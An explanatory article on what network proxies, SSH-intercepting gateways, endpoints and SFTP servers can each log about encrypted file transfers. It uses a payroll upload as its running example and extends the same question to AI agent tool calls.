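# Logging encrypted SFTP transfers and AI agent tool calls: what a proxy, an endpoint, a gateway and a provider can each record

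## What a network proxy records, and what a tool call is

An audit trail is a chronological record of activity on a computer system, used to establish who did what, when, and to which data. For a long time, a device at the edge of an organisation's network could record outgoing files for an audit trail, because file transfers crossed the network as readable text. Two changes have made this harder. Many transfers now use SFTP, the SSH File Transfer Protocol, which moves files inside an encrypted Secure Shell (SSH) session. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out, can now also send files over encrypted channels, sometimes from machines outside the organisation's network.

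Suppose a payroll clerk sends payroll.csv, a 2,000,000-byte file, to a business partner, and later asks an AI agent to send the same file. In both cases, the company would like a log entry showing that payroll.csv reached the partner, when it was sent, and from which account.

### What an audit trail is for

*An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives audit trails four uses: holding individuals accountable, reconstructing events after something goes wrong, detecting intrusions, and diagnosing faults. Accountability matters most where people already have permission to do what they are doing. In the handbook's example, staff in a personnel office may all open the records they are responsible for. Access controls will not stop one of them from misusing that permission, but an audit trail can reveal that one employee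 prints far more records than the others, perhaps to sell them. Similarly, the payroll clerk opens payroll.csv as part of the job, so distinguishing a routine transfer from a leak requires a record of where the file went.

According to the handbook, each record should give the time, the user, the command and the result. The handbook also recommends recording the command's arguments, because knowing that someone tried to delete a log file is much more useful than knowing only that they ran a delete command. Likewise, a transfer record is more useful if it names the file, such as payroll.csv, than if it shows only that a file was sent. A more recent NIST control, reproduced on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, requires each record to establish six things: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved.

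A log also has to be trustworthy, which requires integrity, meaning that nobody can alter its entries unnoticed, and completeness, meaning that it leaves out nothing that happened. Logs that a machine keeps about itself have weak integrity, because whoever controls the machine may control the log. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, published in 2006, advises particular caution about logs from a host that an attacker has broken into, and suggests checking other logs too. One of its sample entries, from a Windows computer, records that a user cleared the audit log. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a control under which organisations store audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited, so that a compromise of the audited system does not also reach its records.

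This is much of the appeal of logging at the network perimeter, the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet, where firewalls and proxies sit. A forward proxy is a server that makes outbound connections on behalf of the machines inside, and it can log each one. If the firewall blocks every other way out, one proxy can cover hundreds of computers, and neither the clerk nor malware on the clerk's computer can edit the proxy's log without also breaking into the proxy. The log still misses anything that doesn't pass through the proxy, such as traffic from a laptop on a home connection or a file carried out on a USB stick.

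### The easy case: plain FTP

FTP, the File Transfer Protocol, is the case in which perimeter logging works as its designers would wish. Postel and Reynolds (1985), in *File Transfer Protocol*, specified a system with two connections. The client sends short text commands over a control connection, and the file itself travels over a separate data connection. To upload payroll.csv, the client would send something like this (the account name is invented):

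```
USER acme-payroll
PASS ********
TYPE I
PASV
STOR payroll.csv
QUIT
```

USER names the account on the partner's server and PASS gives its password. TYPE I selects binary transfer, and PASV makes the server open a port for the data connection. STOR stores the incoming data under the name that follows, replacing any existing file of that name. The server answers each command with a three-digit code and a line of text; code 226 after the upload means the transfer is complete. None of this is encrypted, so every device along the way can read it.

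Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, can act as a go-between for FTP. According to Squid's *Native FTP proxying*, the proxy receives each command from the client, applies the organisation's access rules, forwards the command to the server and writes a log entry. The entry can include the client's address, the server's name and address, the account name, the command with its arguments, the status code, the time taken and the size of the file. For the clerk's upload, an entry with those fields might look as follows. It is illustrative, with made-up addresses and times and a simplified layout:

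```
time=2026-12-01T14:02:11Z client=10.0.4.17
server=ftp.partner.example user=acme-payroll
command="STOR payroll.csv" status=226
bytes=2000000 duration=1.6s
```

A proxy has to count the bytes that pass over the data connection to record a file's size, because the STOR command carries a file name but no length. Zeek's *ftp.log* documentation gives an example from Zeek, a network monitor that reads passing traffic without relaying it. A client downloads a small file from a public server. Zeek's FTP log records the file's full path, a size of 74 bytes and the reply "Transfer complete", and its separate connection log shows 74 bytes crossing the data connection. The partner can keep a matching record at the other end. ProFTPD's *xferlog*, the manual page for a common FTP server's transfer log, describes a format that puts the time, remote host, file size, file name, direction, user name and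 completion status on a single line. The two organisations can compare entries if they disagree about what happened.

This entry identifies a computer and an account, but not necessarily the person using them. *Network Log Forensics*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, warns that an IP address in a log is not an identity, partly because a computer may hold an address for only a few hours. The account acme-payroll belongs to the partner's server, and several clerks may share it. The file name can also be misleading. FTP clients can change directory before uploading, and Squid does not track the current directory, so an analyst has to piece together the full path from earlier entries. Directory links make even that unreliable on some servers. Someone could also rename a customer database payroll.csv before sending it.

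The larger objection to FTP is that anyone who can tap the line between the company and its partner can read what the proxy reads, including passwords and the salaries in payroll.csv. Zeek's sample log entry contains the user's password, although for this anonymous login it was only an e-mail address. Squid strips passwords from its own log, but they still cross the network unencrypted.

### What changes when the session is encrypted

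Encryption in transit removes that weakness. The two ends of a connection agree on secret keys, the sender encrypts everything with them, and only the receiver can decrypt it. Websites and most online services do this with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind HTTPS. SFTP uses SSH, which has its own way of agreeing on keys. In either case, a device in the middle still handles every byte and can record the addresses, the amount of data and the timing, but it cannot read file names or commands such as STOR.

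*SFTP proxy*, a blog post by bazsi, a developer of a commercial SSH gateway, says that encryption prevents eavesdropping but also stops security devices at the perimeter from controlling the traffic. Once a firewall permits outgoing SSH connections, whole file systems can cross it without anyone noticing. The post offers two remedies, which are to go back to FTP or to buy a device like the author's that decrypts the session in the middle. The post is right that an ordinary perimeter device can't see the file names, but its author had a product to sell, and companies have other options. NIST's log guide points out that where traffic is encrypted, much of the useful information can only come from the applications themselves, which suggests logging at one of the two ends.

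A network proxy can either relay an encrypted session, passing the bytes along unchanged, or intercept it. To intercept a session, the proxy ends the client's encrypted connection itself and opens a second one to the destination, decrypting the data it receives and encrypting it again before sending it on. The proxy can then read and log the commands, file names and file contents. This works only if the client accepts the proxy in place of the real server. With TLS, a company usually arranges this by installing its own certificate authority on its computers, so that they trust certificates issued by the proxy. Interception also adds a place where the data can be read in plaintext, including by an attacker who takes over the proxy.

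Web proxies normally relay, and they have a standard mechanism for it. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the specification of the language that browsers and web servers speak, defines a request called CONNECT. Suppose the clerk uploads payroll.csv through the partner's HTTPS website instead of by FTP. The clerk's browser first sends the proxy a short request:

```
CONNECT files.partner.example:443 HTTP/1.1
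Host: files.partner.example:443
```

The request gives only a host and a port number, with no page address and no file name. The proxy opens a connection to that host and replies with a success code. From then on it is a tunnel, in Fielding's words a "blind relay", copying bytes in both directions until one side hangs up. The browser now sets up TLS with the partner's server through the tunnel, and the name payroll.csv travels inside the encryption. NIST's log guide notes that web proxies often keep a record of every web address that users visit. For tunnelled traffic that record shrinks to the host and port. An illustrative entry for this upload would be:

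```
time=2026-12-01T14:31:40Z client=10.0.4.17
request="CONNECT files.partner.example:443" status=200
bytes_sent=2005310 duration=1.7s
```

The byte count is slightly above 2,000,000 because the web request and the encryption add some of their own. Set against the six items in the NIST control, the two entries compare like this:

| What a record must establish | Plain FTP through a proxy | HTTPS through a CONNECT tunnel |
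|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Upload of a file | A tunnel opened; its use is unknown |
| When | Start time and duration | Start time and duration |
| Where | ftp.partner.example | files.partner.example, port 443 |
| Source | Address of the clerk's computer | Address of the clerk's computer |
| Outcome | The server confirmed the transfer | The tunnel opened; the fate of the file is unknown |
| Who and what | Account on the server, payroll.csv | Account on the proxy, if it requires a login; no file name |

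In the FTP entry, the partner sends 226 to confirm that the transfer finished. The 200 in the CONNECT entry means only that the proxy reached the partner's server, so it would appear even if the server then refused the file.

CONNECT tunnels can also carry SSH or FTP traffic that a network would otherwise block, according to MDN's *CONNECT request method*, a reference page for web developers. Fielding recommends that proxies restrict tunnels to a limited set of ports or a list of approved destinations. Restricting where a tunnel may go does not reveal what passes through it.

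### When an agent sends the file

Now suppose the clerk types "send this month's payroll file to our partner" into an AI agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes a chatbot, which answers, from an agent, which acts. Under its definition, an agent can reach a language model, has tools that act on its surroundings (such as a command line, the file system or a browser), and runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions.

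The loop is simple. The agent program sends the model the clerk's request along with descriptions of the available tools. The model can reply with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The agent program reads the call, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which then chooses the next step. This continues until the model produces a final answer. A tool call to upload the file might look like this, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The example is illustrative, and the exact layout varies between model providers:

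```
{
  "type": "tool_call",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "upload_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "/home/clerk/payroll.csv",
    "destination": "sftp://files.partner.example/incoming/"
  }
}
```

This tool call is close to the FTP log entry, with a command, a file name and a destination in readable form. But it is only a request, which can fail. The model generates the text, and a separate piece of software opens the SFTP session and moves the bytes. Confirming that the file arrived requires the tool result, which might report success and 2,000,000 bytes sent, but is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. An auditor would want both the call and the result, with the time and the user attached.

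The user field may also fail to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's, a distinction worth keeping for accountability. Agents of this kind run with the privileges of the person who started them, as Canale and Soulis point out, so a log may show the clerk's account whether the clerk or the agent chose to send the file.

An agent's tools can be part of the agent program or be provided by separate programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, defines how an agent discovers and calls tools in separate programs, called MCP servers. An MCP server can run on the clerk's own computer or on another computer reached over the internet.

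The agent's upload can involve at least two connections: one between the agent and the model, which carries the tool call, and one between the tool and the partner, which carries the file. Both are normally encrypted. Canale and Soulis note that the network shows only an encrypted connection to a model provider's service, not which program on the computer opened it. Depending on how the tool runs, the file transfer may not cross the company's network.

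Four places besides the network edge could hold a record: the endpoint (the machine the clerk or agent is working on), a gateway through which the company deliberately routes its traffic, the provider that runs the model, and the service that receives the file. When the channel is encrypted, which of them can produce an entry as complete as the FTP one, and who else can read the payroll as a result?

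## An SFTP upload through an ordinary proxy

Suppose the partner shuts down its FTP server and asks the clerk to send payroll.csv by SFTP. SFTP is a separate protocol, not FTP with encryption added. It has its own messages for opening, writing and closing files, and it normally runs inside an SSH session. The clerk's SFTP client connects through the company's forward proxy, which relays the session without decrypting it.

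*The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) divides SSH into three layers. The transport layer negotiates encryption keys, checks the server's identity and encrypts the other layers' data. The authentication layer logs the user in. The connection layer then divides the encrypted connection into channels, and SFTP runs in one of them. This order matters for logging because encryption begins before the client sends a user name or requests a service.

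### What travels in the clear

The client first sends the proxy a CONNECT request for files.partner.example on port 22, the usual port for SSH. The proxy opens a TCP connection to the partner's server, then relays data in both directions between the client and the server.

The first bytes are readable. According to Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol*, each side must send a line of text giving the protocol version and the name of its software. For this session the two lines might be:

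```
SSH-2.0-OpenSSH_10.0
SSH-2.0-PartnerTransfer_4.2
```

A device that reads the client's line could often distinguish a script from the clerk's usual program, because scripts that use Paramiko, a Python library for SSH, normally send a line containing "paramiko". The line doesn't help if an agent runs the same program as the clerk, and anyone can modify a client to send a different name.

Each side then sends 16 random bytes and lists of the methods it supports for exchanging keys, proving the server's identity, encrypting data, detecting changes to the data and compressing it. Each list starts with the preferred method. Both sides use the first cipher on the client's list that the server also supports, so anyone who reads both lists can work out which cipher they will use. Nothing sent so far contains a file name or an account name.

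### How the two ends agree on a key

The client and server now need a shared secret, although anyone on the path can read what they send. The 2006 specification uses a method called Diffie-Hellman. Both sides start with the same two public numbers, a large prime *p* and a second number *g*. The client picks a random secret number *x* and sends *e* = *g*^*x* mod *p*, the remainder when *g*^*x* is divided by *p*. The server picks its own secret *y* and sends *f* = *g*^*y* mod *p*. The client then calculates *f*^*x* mod *p*, and the server calculates *e*^*y* mod *p*. Both get the same number, *K*, because both calculations equal *g*^(*xy*) mod *p*.

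Suppose *p* is 23 and *g* is 2. If the client picks *x* = 6, it sends 18, the remainder when 64 is divided by 23. If the server picks *y* = 9, it sends 6, the remainder when 512 is divided by 23. The client works out 6^6 mod 23, the server works out 18^9 mod 23, and both get 12. A device in the middle has 23, 2, 18 and 6 but not 12. It could quickly find 12 by trying every possible *x*, because the numbers are so small, but nobody has published a practical way to find the shared number when *p* is a 2,048-bit prime, which has more than 600 digits.

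At this point the client shares a secret with someone, but it has no proof that the other party is the partner's server. The server provides the proof by signing a value called the exchange hash, *H*, which both ends calculate as follows:

```
H = hash(client version string, server version string,
         client's lists, server's lists,
         server's host key, e, f, K)
```

The lists are the messages in which each side gave the methods it supports, and the host key is the public key by which clients recognise the server. Both sides join the eight items together and hash them into a short value, *H*, which changes if any item changes. The server signs *H* with the matching private key and sends the host key, *f* and the signature, all unencrypted. The client calculates *H* itself and checks the signature against it. If a device on the path had removed the strongest ciphers from one of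 the lists, the two sides would calculate different hashes and the check would fail.

The first *H* also becomes the session identifier, which stays the same even if both ends later agree on new keys. Both ends then calculate their keys from *K*, *H* and the session identifier. Ylonen and Lonvick specify that adding the letter C to the input gives the key for encrypting data from client to server, and adding D gives the key for the opposite direction. Other letters give the keys that protect the data against alteration. Finally, each side sends a short NEWKEYS message and encrypts everything it sends afterwards.

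A device that reads the whole exchange has seven of the eight inputs to *H*, but without the eighth, *K*, it can't calculate *H* or the keys. The session identifier would be a good reference number for matching entries in different logs, and publishing it does not weaken the encryption. The client and the server could both log it, but the proxy can't, so an analyst has to match the proxy's entry to theirs by address and time.

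Storing the encrypted traffic in case of a later dispute does not help much either, because the company can read the recording only if one end has saved the session keys. It could not decrypt the recording with the partner's private host key, because that key only signs the exchange and both ends can discard *x* and *y* afterwards. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

Newer versions of SSH change the key exchange because a large enough quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman. The IESG's *Last Call*, a request for comments from the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a method that combines an elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman with ML-KEM, a newer scheme designed to resist such computers. The IETF publishes the standards for SSH, and by June 2026 its *Secure Shell Maintenance (sshm)* page listed the method as awaiting publication. The method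 makes stored traffic harder to decrypt in future but doesn't change a proxy's log entry.

### The upload, message by message

After NEWKEYS, the client sends a login request containing the account name, acme-payroll, and either a password or a signature made with the user's private key. As in FTP, the password is plain text inside the packet, but SSH's transport layer encrypts the entire packet (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006, *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol*). The signature in a key login covers the session identifier, so it is valid only for that session. This is one reason a device that tries to decrypt SSH in the middle has trouble with key logins.

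The client then opens a channel and asks the server to start the "sftp" subsystem, a built-in service that the client requests by name. This request is the first indication to the server that the clerk wants to transfer a file, and it is already encrypted.

Ylonen and Lehtinen (2001), in *SSH File Transfer Protocol*, define the messages that follow. Stripped of their request numbers, the client's side of the upload looks like this:

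```
INIT   version=3
OPEN   "/incoming/payroll.csv" flags=WRITE,CREAT,TRUNC
WRITE  handle=h1 offset=0       length=32768
WRITE  handle=h1 offset=32768   length=32768
...
WRITE  handle=h1 offset=1998848 length=1152
CLOSE  handle=h1
```

The client and server use INIT to agree on a version of SFTP. OPEN names the file, and its flags tell the server to create the file if it doesn't exist and to empty it if it does. The server replies with a handle (here h1), which is a short label for the open file. Each WRITE contains the handle, a position in the file and a block of data. The server answers every WRITE and the final CLOSE with a status message reporting success or an error.

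The client chooses how much data to put in each WRITE, and every server should be able to accept up to 32,768 bytes. At that size, 61 full writes carry 1,998,848 bytes and a 62nd carries the remaining 1,152. With INIT, OPEN and CLOSE, the client sends 65 requests and receives 65 replies. Real clients often send a few more requests, for example to look up a directory or set the file's timestamp.

Software that could read these messages would have to combine information from several of them to produce an FTP-style log entry. The file name appears only in OPEN, so the software would have to remember which handle belongs to which file. It would also have to add up the writes to get a size and watch for a later RENAME, because a client may upload a file under a temporary name and change the name at the end.

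SFTP has never become a formal internet standard. The IETF's first attempt to make it one ended when draft 13, *SSH File Transfer Protocol* by Galbraith and Saarenmaa (2006), expired. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, still follows the 2001 draft and, according to its *PROTOCOL* file, will not support newer ones. A new attempt, also titled *SSH File Transfer Protocol*, by Nanni, Obser and Snijders (2025), returns to the messages in the 2001 draft. According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting of the IETF's *Secure Shell Maintenance (SSHM) WG*, the person due to write up a later version had forgotten about it since the previous meeting.

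### What remains in the proxy's log

For all this activity, the proxy writes a single entry. An illustrative one is:

```
time=2026-12-01T15:10:22Z client=10.0.4.17
request="CONNECT files.partner.example:22" status=200
bytes_sent=2011840 duration=2.1s
```

The entry lists the destination, the port (22), the start time, the duration and the amount of data sent, about 2 MB. A device at the network perimeter could record somewhat more if it read the opening of the session, but an ordinary proxy doesn't read it.

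| What the session involves | Readable at the perimeter? | In an ordinary proxy log? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the server on port 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Version strings and algorithm lists | Yes | No |
| Host key, *e*, *f* and the signature | Yes | No |
| *K* and *H* | No, neither end sends them | No |
| Account name and proof of identity | No | No |
| Request for the "sftp" subsystem | No | No |
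| File name, 62 writes and the replies | No | Only as part of the byte count |

The byte count is slightly larger than the file because SSH adds padding, headers and check values to its packets. But if the two ends agree to compress the data, the count could fall well below 2,000,000, since a plain-text file of names and salaries may shrink considerably. The algorithm lists would show whether compression was in use, but the proxy has not kept them.

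The entry does not show whether the upload succeeded. The status of 200 again means only that the proxy opened the tunnel. Suppose the client sends all 62 writes and the server holds them in memory before saving them to disk. If the disk is full, the error may appear only when the client closes the file, as Ylonen and Lehtinen mention. The server reports the failure over the encrypted connection, so the proxy cannot read it and records the same 2 MB as it would for a successful upload.

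### A file transfer, a remote shell or a tunnel

The entry also doesn't show that the clerk used SFTP. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) defines channels for terminal sessions, single commands, subsystems and forwarded connections, and a user can have several channels open at once within one SSH connection. The messages that open a channel and state its purpose come after encryption starts, so a remote shell and an SFTP session look much alike at the start.

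Several different activities could produce a log entry with port 22 and 2 MB of outgoing data. The clerk may have uploaded payroll.csv by SFTP. A developer may have pushed source code to a hosting service with Git, a version-control program that can run over SSH. Someone may have opened a remote shell and piped a database export into it, which moves a file without any SFTP messages.

Port forwarding is even harder to account for. It uses an SSH channel to carry another program's connection, such as web or e-mail traffic. Ylonen and Lonvick acknowledge that these protocols may be "undetectably tunneled through a firewall" in breach of a site's policy. With reverse forwarding, the employee's computer makes an outgoing SSH connection, and people outside use it to reach internal machines. The 2 MB might then be documents that an outsider downloaded from an internal website, although the proxy's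 log shows only an employee connecting to a server.

An analyst can guess from the size and timing of packets whether someone is typing commands or uploading files in bulk, because the two produce different patterns. SSH lets software blur these patterns with random padding and dummy messages. The proxy's log gives the analyst little basis for a guess, because it records only the total data transferred and the duration.

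### How the client checks the server

The key exchange proves that the other end holds the private half of a particular host key, but the client must still establish that this key belongs to the partner. Ylonen and Lonvick describe two ways to do this. The client can keep a list of known servers and their keys, which needs no outside organisation but gets harder to maintain as it grows. Alternatively, a certification authority can certify each server's key. The client then stores only the authority's key, but it has to place a great deal of trust in that authority.

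Many users do neither before their first connection. The client accepts whatever key the server presents, saves it, and compares it with the key presented on every later visit, a practice known as trust on first use. This protects the clerk against someone who only listens, even during the first connection, but not against a device that intercepts that connection and presents its own key, which the client will save as the partner's. The clerk can close this gap by phoning the partner and comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the key.

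The working group that designed SSH knew this was a compromise. It recommended that software not normally accept unchecked keys by default. But it also argued that allowing them would make the internet safer overall, because people who found a strict system too inconvenient would keep using older programs with no encryption. The group meant the compromise to last until a system for certifying keys was widely used. Twenty years later, the IETF is still working on a format for such certificates, in a draft by Miller (2026), *SSH Certificate Format*.

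These checks limit what the company's own proxy can do. If it tried to intercept the upload, it could send the client the partner's real host key, which is public. But the proxy's sessions with the client and the server would have different values of *K*, and therefore of *H*, so the partner's signature for the server session would not be valid for the client session. The proxy would need the partner's private key to sign the client's hash. If it sent its own host key instead, a client that had saved the partner's key should display a warning, unless the company had deliberately made the client trust the proxy's key.

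Because the host key crosses the network unencrypted, a perimeter device could record its fingerprint and raise an alarm if the partner's key changed. This would catch some mistakes and attacks. But a matching fingerprint is weak evidence that a dishonest employee connected to the partner, because the device can't calculate *H* and so can't check the server's signature. The employee could use a modified client that ignores a failed signature check, and connect to an accomplice's server that sends the partner's public key with an invalid signature. The device would then record the partner's fingerprint for a session with someone else.

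### FTPS uses certificates

FTPS, which people often confuse with SFTP, is FTP encrypted with TLS. The client still sends USER, PASS and STOR, and the server identifies itself with the kind of TLS certificate that websites use. If the company has installed its own certificate authority to decrypt web traffic, an FTPS client that relies on the computer's list of trusted authorities will accept a certificate made by the company's proxy, and the clerk won't have to approve a new key. SSH clients don't normally consult that list, so the company has to arrange trust in an SSH gateway separately.

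FTPS also keeps FTP's single control connection and separate connection for each transfer. A perimeter device can count and measure the data connections without decrypting anything, and so estimate roughly how many files moved and how large they were. In SFTP, ten files can travel through a single channel and appear in the log as one total.

An FTPS client can keep a file encrypted while leaving its name readable. FTP's security extensions include a command, CCC, that returns the control connection to plain text after login. A proxy could then log `STOR payroll.csv` while the file's contents stayed encrypted on the data connection. But someone else on the path could also read the file names or insert commands, and a server may refuse CCC. SFTP has no equivalent, because it sends file names and contents through the same encrypted channel.

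### What blocking port 22 achieves

A company that doesn't want to buy a decrypting gateway has two poor options: let SSH out unmonitored or go back to FTP. Balázs Scheidler, who wrote the post about SFTP proxies in February 2008, gives several reasons for leaving FTP, including plain-text passwords and "bounce attacks", in which an attacker uses an FTP server to connect to a third machine.

Scheidler is right about what happens inside the session. But a firewall can still control whether a session takes place, and between which machines.

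Blocking port 22 stops any SSH program that uses the default port, including a script or an agent that runs the standard sftp command. Because SSH works over any reliable connection, a determined person can still run a server outside the company on port 443 and reach it through a tunnel that the proxy allows for websites. A firewall that inspects the first bytes can catch this by looking for the "SSH-" at the start of the version string, unless the person has also wrapped the session in TLS. The block also stops the clerk's legitimate upload, and the clerk may turn to e-mail or a file-sharing website instead.

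Allowing port 22 only to listed destinations is more useful. The company could permit connections to files.partner.example, refuse all others, and require every upload to start from one designated computer. Scheidler mentions restricting SFTP to trusted clients, which a firewall can do by address without decrypting anything. These rules would stop an employee from sending payroll.csv to an arbitrary server over port 22. A 2 MB connection to the partner on the usual payroll day would also be reasonable evidence that the monthly transfer took place, though not proof of which file was sent.

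The byte count helps with Scheidler's most alarming example, in which a complete file system crosses the firewall unnoticed. Someone reviewing the proxy's log would notice 200 GB going to a partner that normally receives 2 MB a month, but not a customer database sent in place of a payroll.csv of the same size.

How well a list of permitted destinations works also depends on how the partner configures its server. If the server allows port forwarding, an employee can log in and open a channel through it to a third machine. The company's proxy will record a permitted connection to files.partner.example, while the data continues to a machine that is not on the list. The partner can switch forwarding off, but the company cannot check this from its proxy log.

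## Gateways that open SSH sessions, and logs kept by the SFTP server

The company could replace its forward proxy with a gateway that decrypts the clerk's SFTP session, reads the messages and encrypts them again. The gateway could log the account, the path /incoming/payroll.csv, the transfer size of 2,000,000 bytes and the server's replies. Several companies sell SSH gateways, but SSH is designed to prevent interception, and some of these gateways record little about file transfers. The company could instead collect the log from the SFTP server, which has to decrypt the session anyway.

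### Two sessions in place of one

When the clerk connects, the gateway answers in place of the partner's server and opens its own SSH session to the real server. Each session has its own key exchange. With the small numbers used earlier, *p* = 23 and *g* = 2, the client's secret is again 6, so it sends 18, and the server's secret is again 9, so it sends 6. This time the gateway keeps both messages and sends its own numbers instead, using 5 as its secret for the client's session and 3 for the server's session.

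| | Client and gateway | Gateway and server |
|---|---|---|
| *e*, from the connecting side | 18 | 8 |
| *f*, from the answering side | 9 | 6 |
| Shared secret *K* | 3 | 9 |
| Host key | The gateway's | The partner's |
| Exchange hash | *H*₁ | *H*₂ |

The gateway has both shared secrets, so it can decrypt what arrives from the client and re-encrypt it for the server. The two exchange hashes differ because each covers the *e*, *f*, *K* and host key of its own session.

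The gateway can't make the two hashes match and still read the session. If it relayed the key-exchange values 18 and 6 unchanged, the client and the server would calculate the same hash, but the gateway would not know their shared secret and could not read anything. Unless it breaks the key exchange or obtains the keys from one end, a device that reads an SSH session leaves the two ends with different session identifiers. An analyst then can't use the identifier to match the client's log to the server's unless the gateway records both identifiers.

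A gateway can open an SSH session only if the client accepts the gateway's host key. The gateway uses the same technique as the attacks that Ylonen and Lonvick warn are possible when clients don't check host keys, but it has the company's permission.

### Why key logins fail and passwords pass

To log in with a key, the clerk's client signs a block of data with the clerk's private key. Ylonen and Lonvick specify its contents and their order:

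```
session identifier
message type        (login request)
user name           acme-payroll
service name        ssh-connection
method              publickey
TRUE
key algorithm
user's public key
```

The client puts *H*₁ on the first line because *H*₁ identifies its session with the gateway. If the gateway forwards the signature to the partner's server, the server builds the same block with *H*₂ on the first line, finds that the signature doesn't match, and rejects the login. The gateway can't produce a correct signature itself, because the clerk's private key stays on the clerk's computer.

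The login fails at a late stage. A client may first check, without signing anything, whether the server would accept a particular key. The gateway can relay that query, and the server will confirm that it would. The server then rejects the signature made with the same key, so a support technician could easily suspect a fault in the key.

A password isn't tied to a particular session, so the gateway can decrypt the login request, read the password and use it to log in to the server in the second session. The password stays valid until someone changes it. An intruder on the gateway could therefore collect the passwords of everyone who connects and log in to the partner's server from somewhere else. Moving staff from keys to passwords to suit a gateway makes their logins easier to steal.

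The signature protects the account acme-payroll but not the file. Suppose an attacker intercepts the clerk's first connection and the client accepts the attacker's host key. The attacker's device can accept the clerk's signature as a valid login, since it matches *H*₁, and then act as an SFTP server, to which the client uploads payroll.csv. The attacker gets everyone's salary data without reaching the partner's server. Only a proper check of the host key prevents this.

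A gateway therefore needs another way to log in to the server. It can relay a password or use its own credentials. It could also use SSH agent forwarding (unrelated to AI agents), which lets a machine the user has logged in to request further signatures from the user's computer. The gateway could then request a signature over *H*₂, but it could also request signatures for any other server that accepts the same key, unless the user's computer limits what it will sign.

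### Logging files, or only looking for tunnels

BalaBit's Shell Control Box, the product that bazsi promoted in 2008, was an early attempt at a full solution. Its developers wrote their own version of the SSH protocol on top of Zorp, their firewall software, and used no OpenSSH code. It could sit in the network path without the clerk having to change any settings. It could restrict which kinds of SSH channel a user opened, and it could log transactions. A gateway that follows the OPEN, WRITE and CLOSE messages of an SFTP session has everything it needs for an entry like this illustrative one:

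```
time=2026-12-01T15:10:22Z client=10.0.4.17
server=files.partner.example user=acme-payroll
action=upload path="/incoming/payroll.csv"
bytes=2000000 status=OK
```

This restores the plain-FTP log entry while keeping the data encrypted on the internet. The payroll is now readable inside the gateway, however.

A gateway that can read the transfer can also stop it. A patent filing on RPX's *Controlling and auditing SFTP file transfers* page claims a gateway that intercepts the session, identifies a request to transfer a file, and allows or refuses it based on the file's name or contents. The gateway could also scan files for viruses and confidential data. The name is easy to check because it arrives in the OPEN message before any data. Checking the contents is harder because the gateway has to either hold back the writes until it has seen enough of the file, or let them through and cut the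 transfer off partway. A sender can defeat the contents check by encrypting the file before uploading it.

Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker, uses interception for a narrower purpose, which is to block SSH tunnels. According to the company's *SSH Proxy*, the firewall opens the usual two sessions and then checks the type of each channel. It blocks three types as tunnelling: forwarded connections in either direction, and X11, which carries graphical windows. It allows the remaining type, "session", which carries SSH traffic such as SFTP.

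Decrypting SSH at the firewall stops employees from hiding a tunnel inside a permitted SSH connection, which is one of the worst gaps in an ordinary proxy's log. It adds little to the record of payroll.csv's transfer. Remote shells, single commands and SFTP all run in "session" channels, so the channel type does not distinguish an upload from a remote login. The documentation states that the firewall only looks for port forwarding and does not inspect the contents of SSH tunnels. The firewall decrypts the file's name along with everything else, but the documentation describes no log entry for it.

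Key logins fail when this feature is on. Palo Alto Networks recommends user names and passwords instead, and tells administrators to exclude from decryption any servers that require keys. An organisation that follows this advice has the least visibility into servers that require keys, which are a stronger form of login than passwords.

The firewall also uses one key of its own for all the SSH sessions it decrypts. If an attack beyond the firewall changed the partner's host key, the clerk's client would still receive the firewall's familiar key and show no warning. The firewall would have to check the partner's key instead.

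### Certificates in place of users' keys

Cloudflare, which carries and filters internet traffic for other organisations, released a different design in October 2024. *Fearless SSH* (Goldberg, Samborski and Lipman) describes a proxy that avoids the signature problem by not using the user's key to log in.

It relies on SSH certificates. An SSH certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that the holder of a given key may log in under the account names it lists. The administrator of each server installs the authority's public key once, and the server then accepts any valid certificate from that authority without needing a list of users' keys.

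The connection proceeds in this order:

1. The clerk signs in to Cloudflare's client program on the computer, which sends the SSH traffic to Cloudflare. The proxy learns who the user is from this program.
2. The proxy checks the company's policy, which sets out who may reach which server and under which account. If the policy forbids the connection, the proxy refuses it and logs the refusal.
3. The proxy connects to the server as an SSH client. It presents a certificate for the requested account, which Cloudflare's authority has just issued.
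4. The proxy answers the clerk's SSH client as a server, and tells it that no further login is necessary.

In step 3 the proxy signs *H*₂ with its own key, so the signature matches the server's session. The certificate expires after three minutes, but a session opened before then can continue for much longer. Goldberg and colleagues chose three minutes to leave little time for misuse while allowing for slow connections.

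The proxy still needs a host key to show the clerk's client. It can't use the server's key, since it lacks the private half. A new key for every connection would set off a warning each time, and a single fixed key would hide changes in the server's key, as Palo Alto's does. Cloudflare's solution is to calculate a substitute:

```
substitute key pair = derived from hash(account secret, server's host key)
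```

The substitute key stays the same as long as the server's host key does, so the clerk has to approve it only once. If the host key changes, the substitute changes too, and the client shows its usual warning. The secret is necessary because the host key is public, and anyone could otherwise calculate the private half of the substitute and impersonate the proxy.

On the first connection, the clerk can no longer phone the partner to compare fingerprints, because the client displays the fingerprint of the substitute key, which the partner has never seen.

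Twingate's *Privileged Access for SSH Overview* describes a similar gateway that the customer runs on its own machines. The gateway also logs in to servers with short-lived certificates. It presents the client with a certificate for its own host key. Twingate's software can add the certificate authority's public key to the client's list of trusted keys, so that the clerk sees no first-connection prompt.

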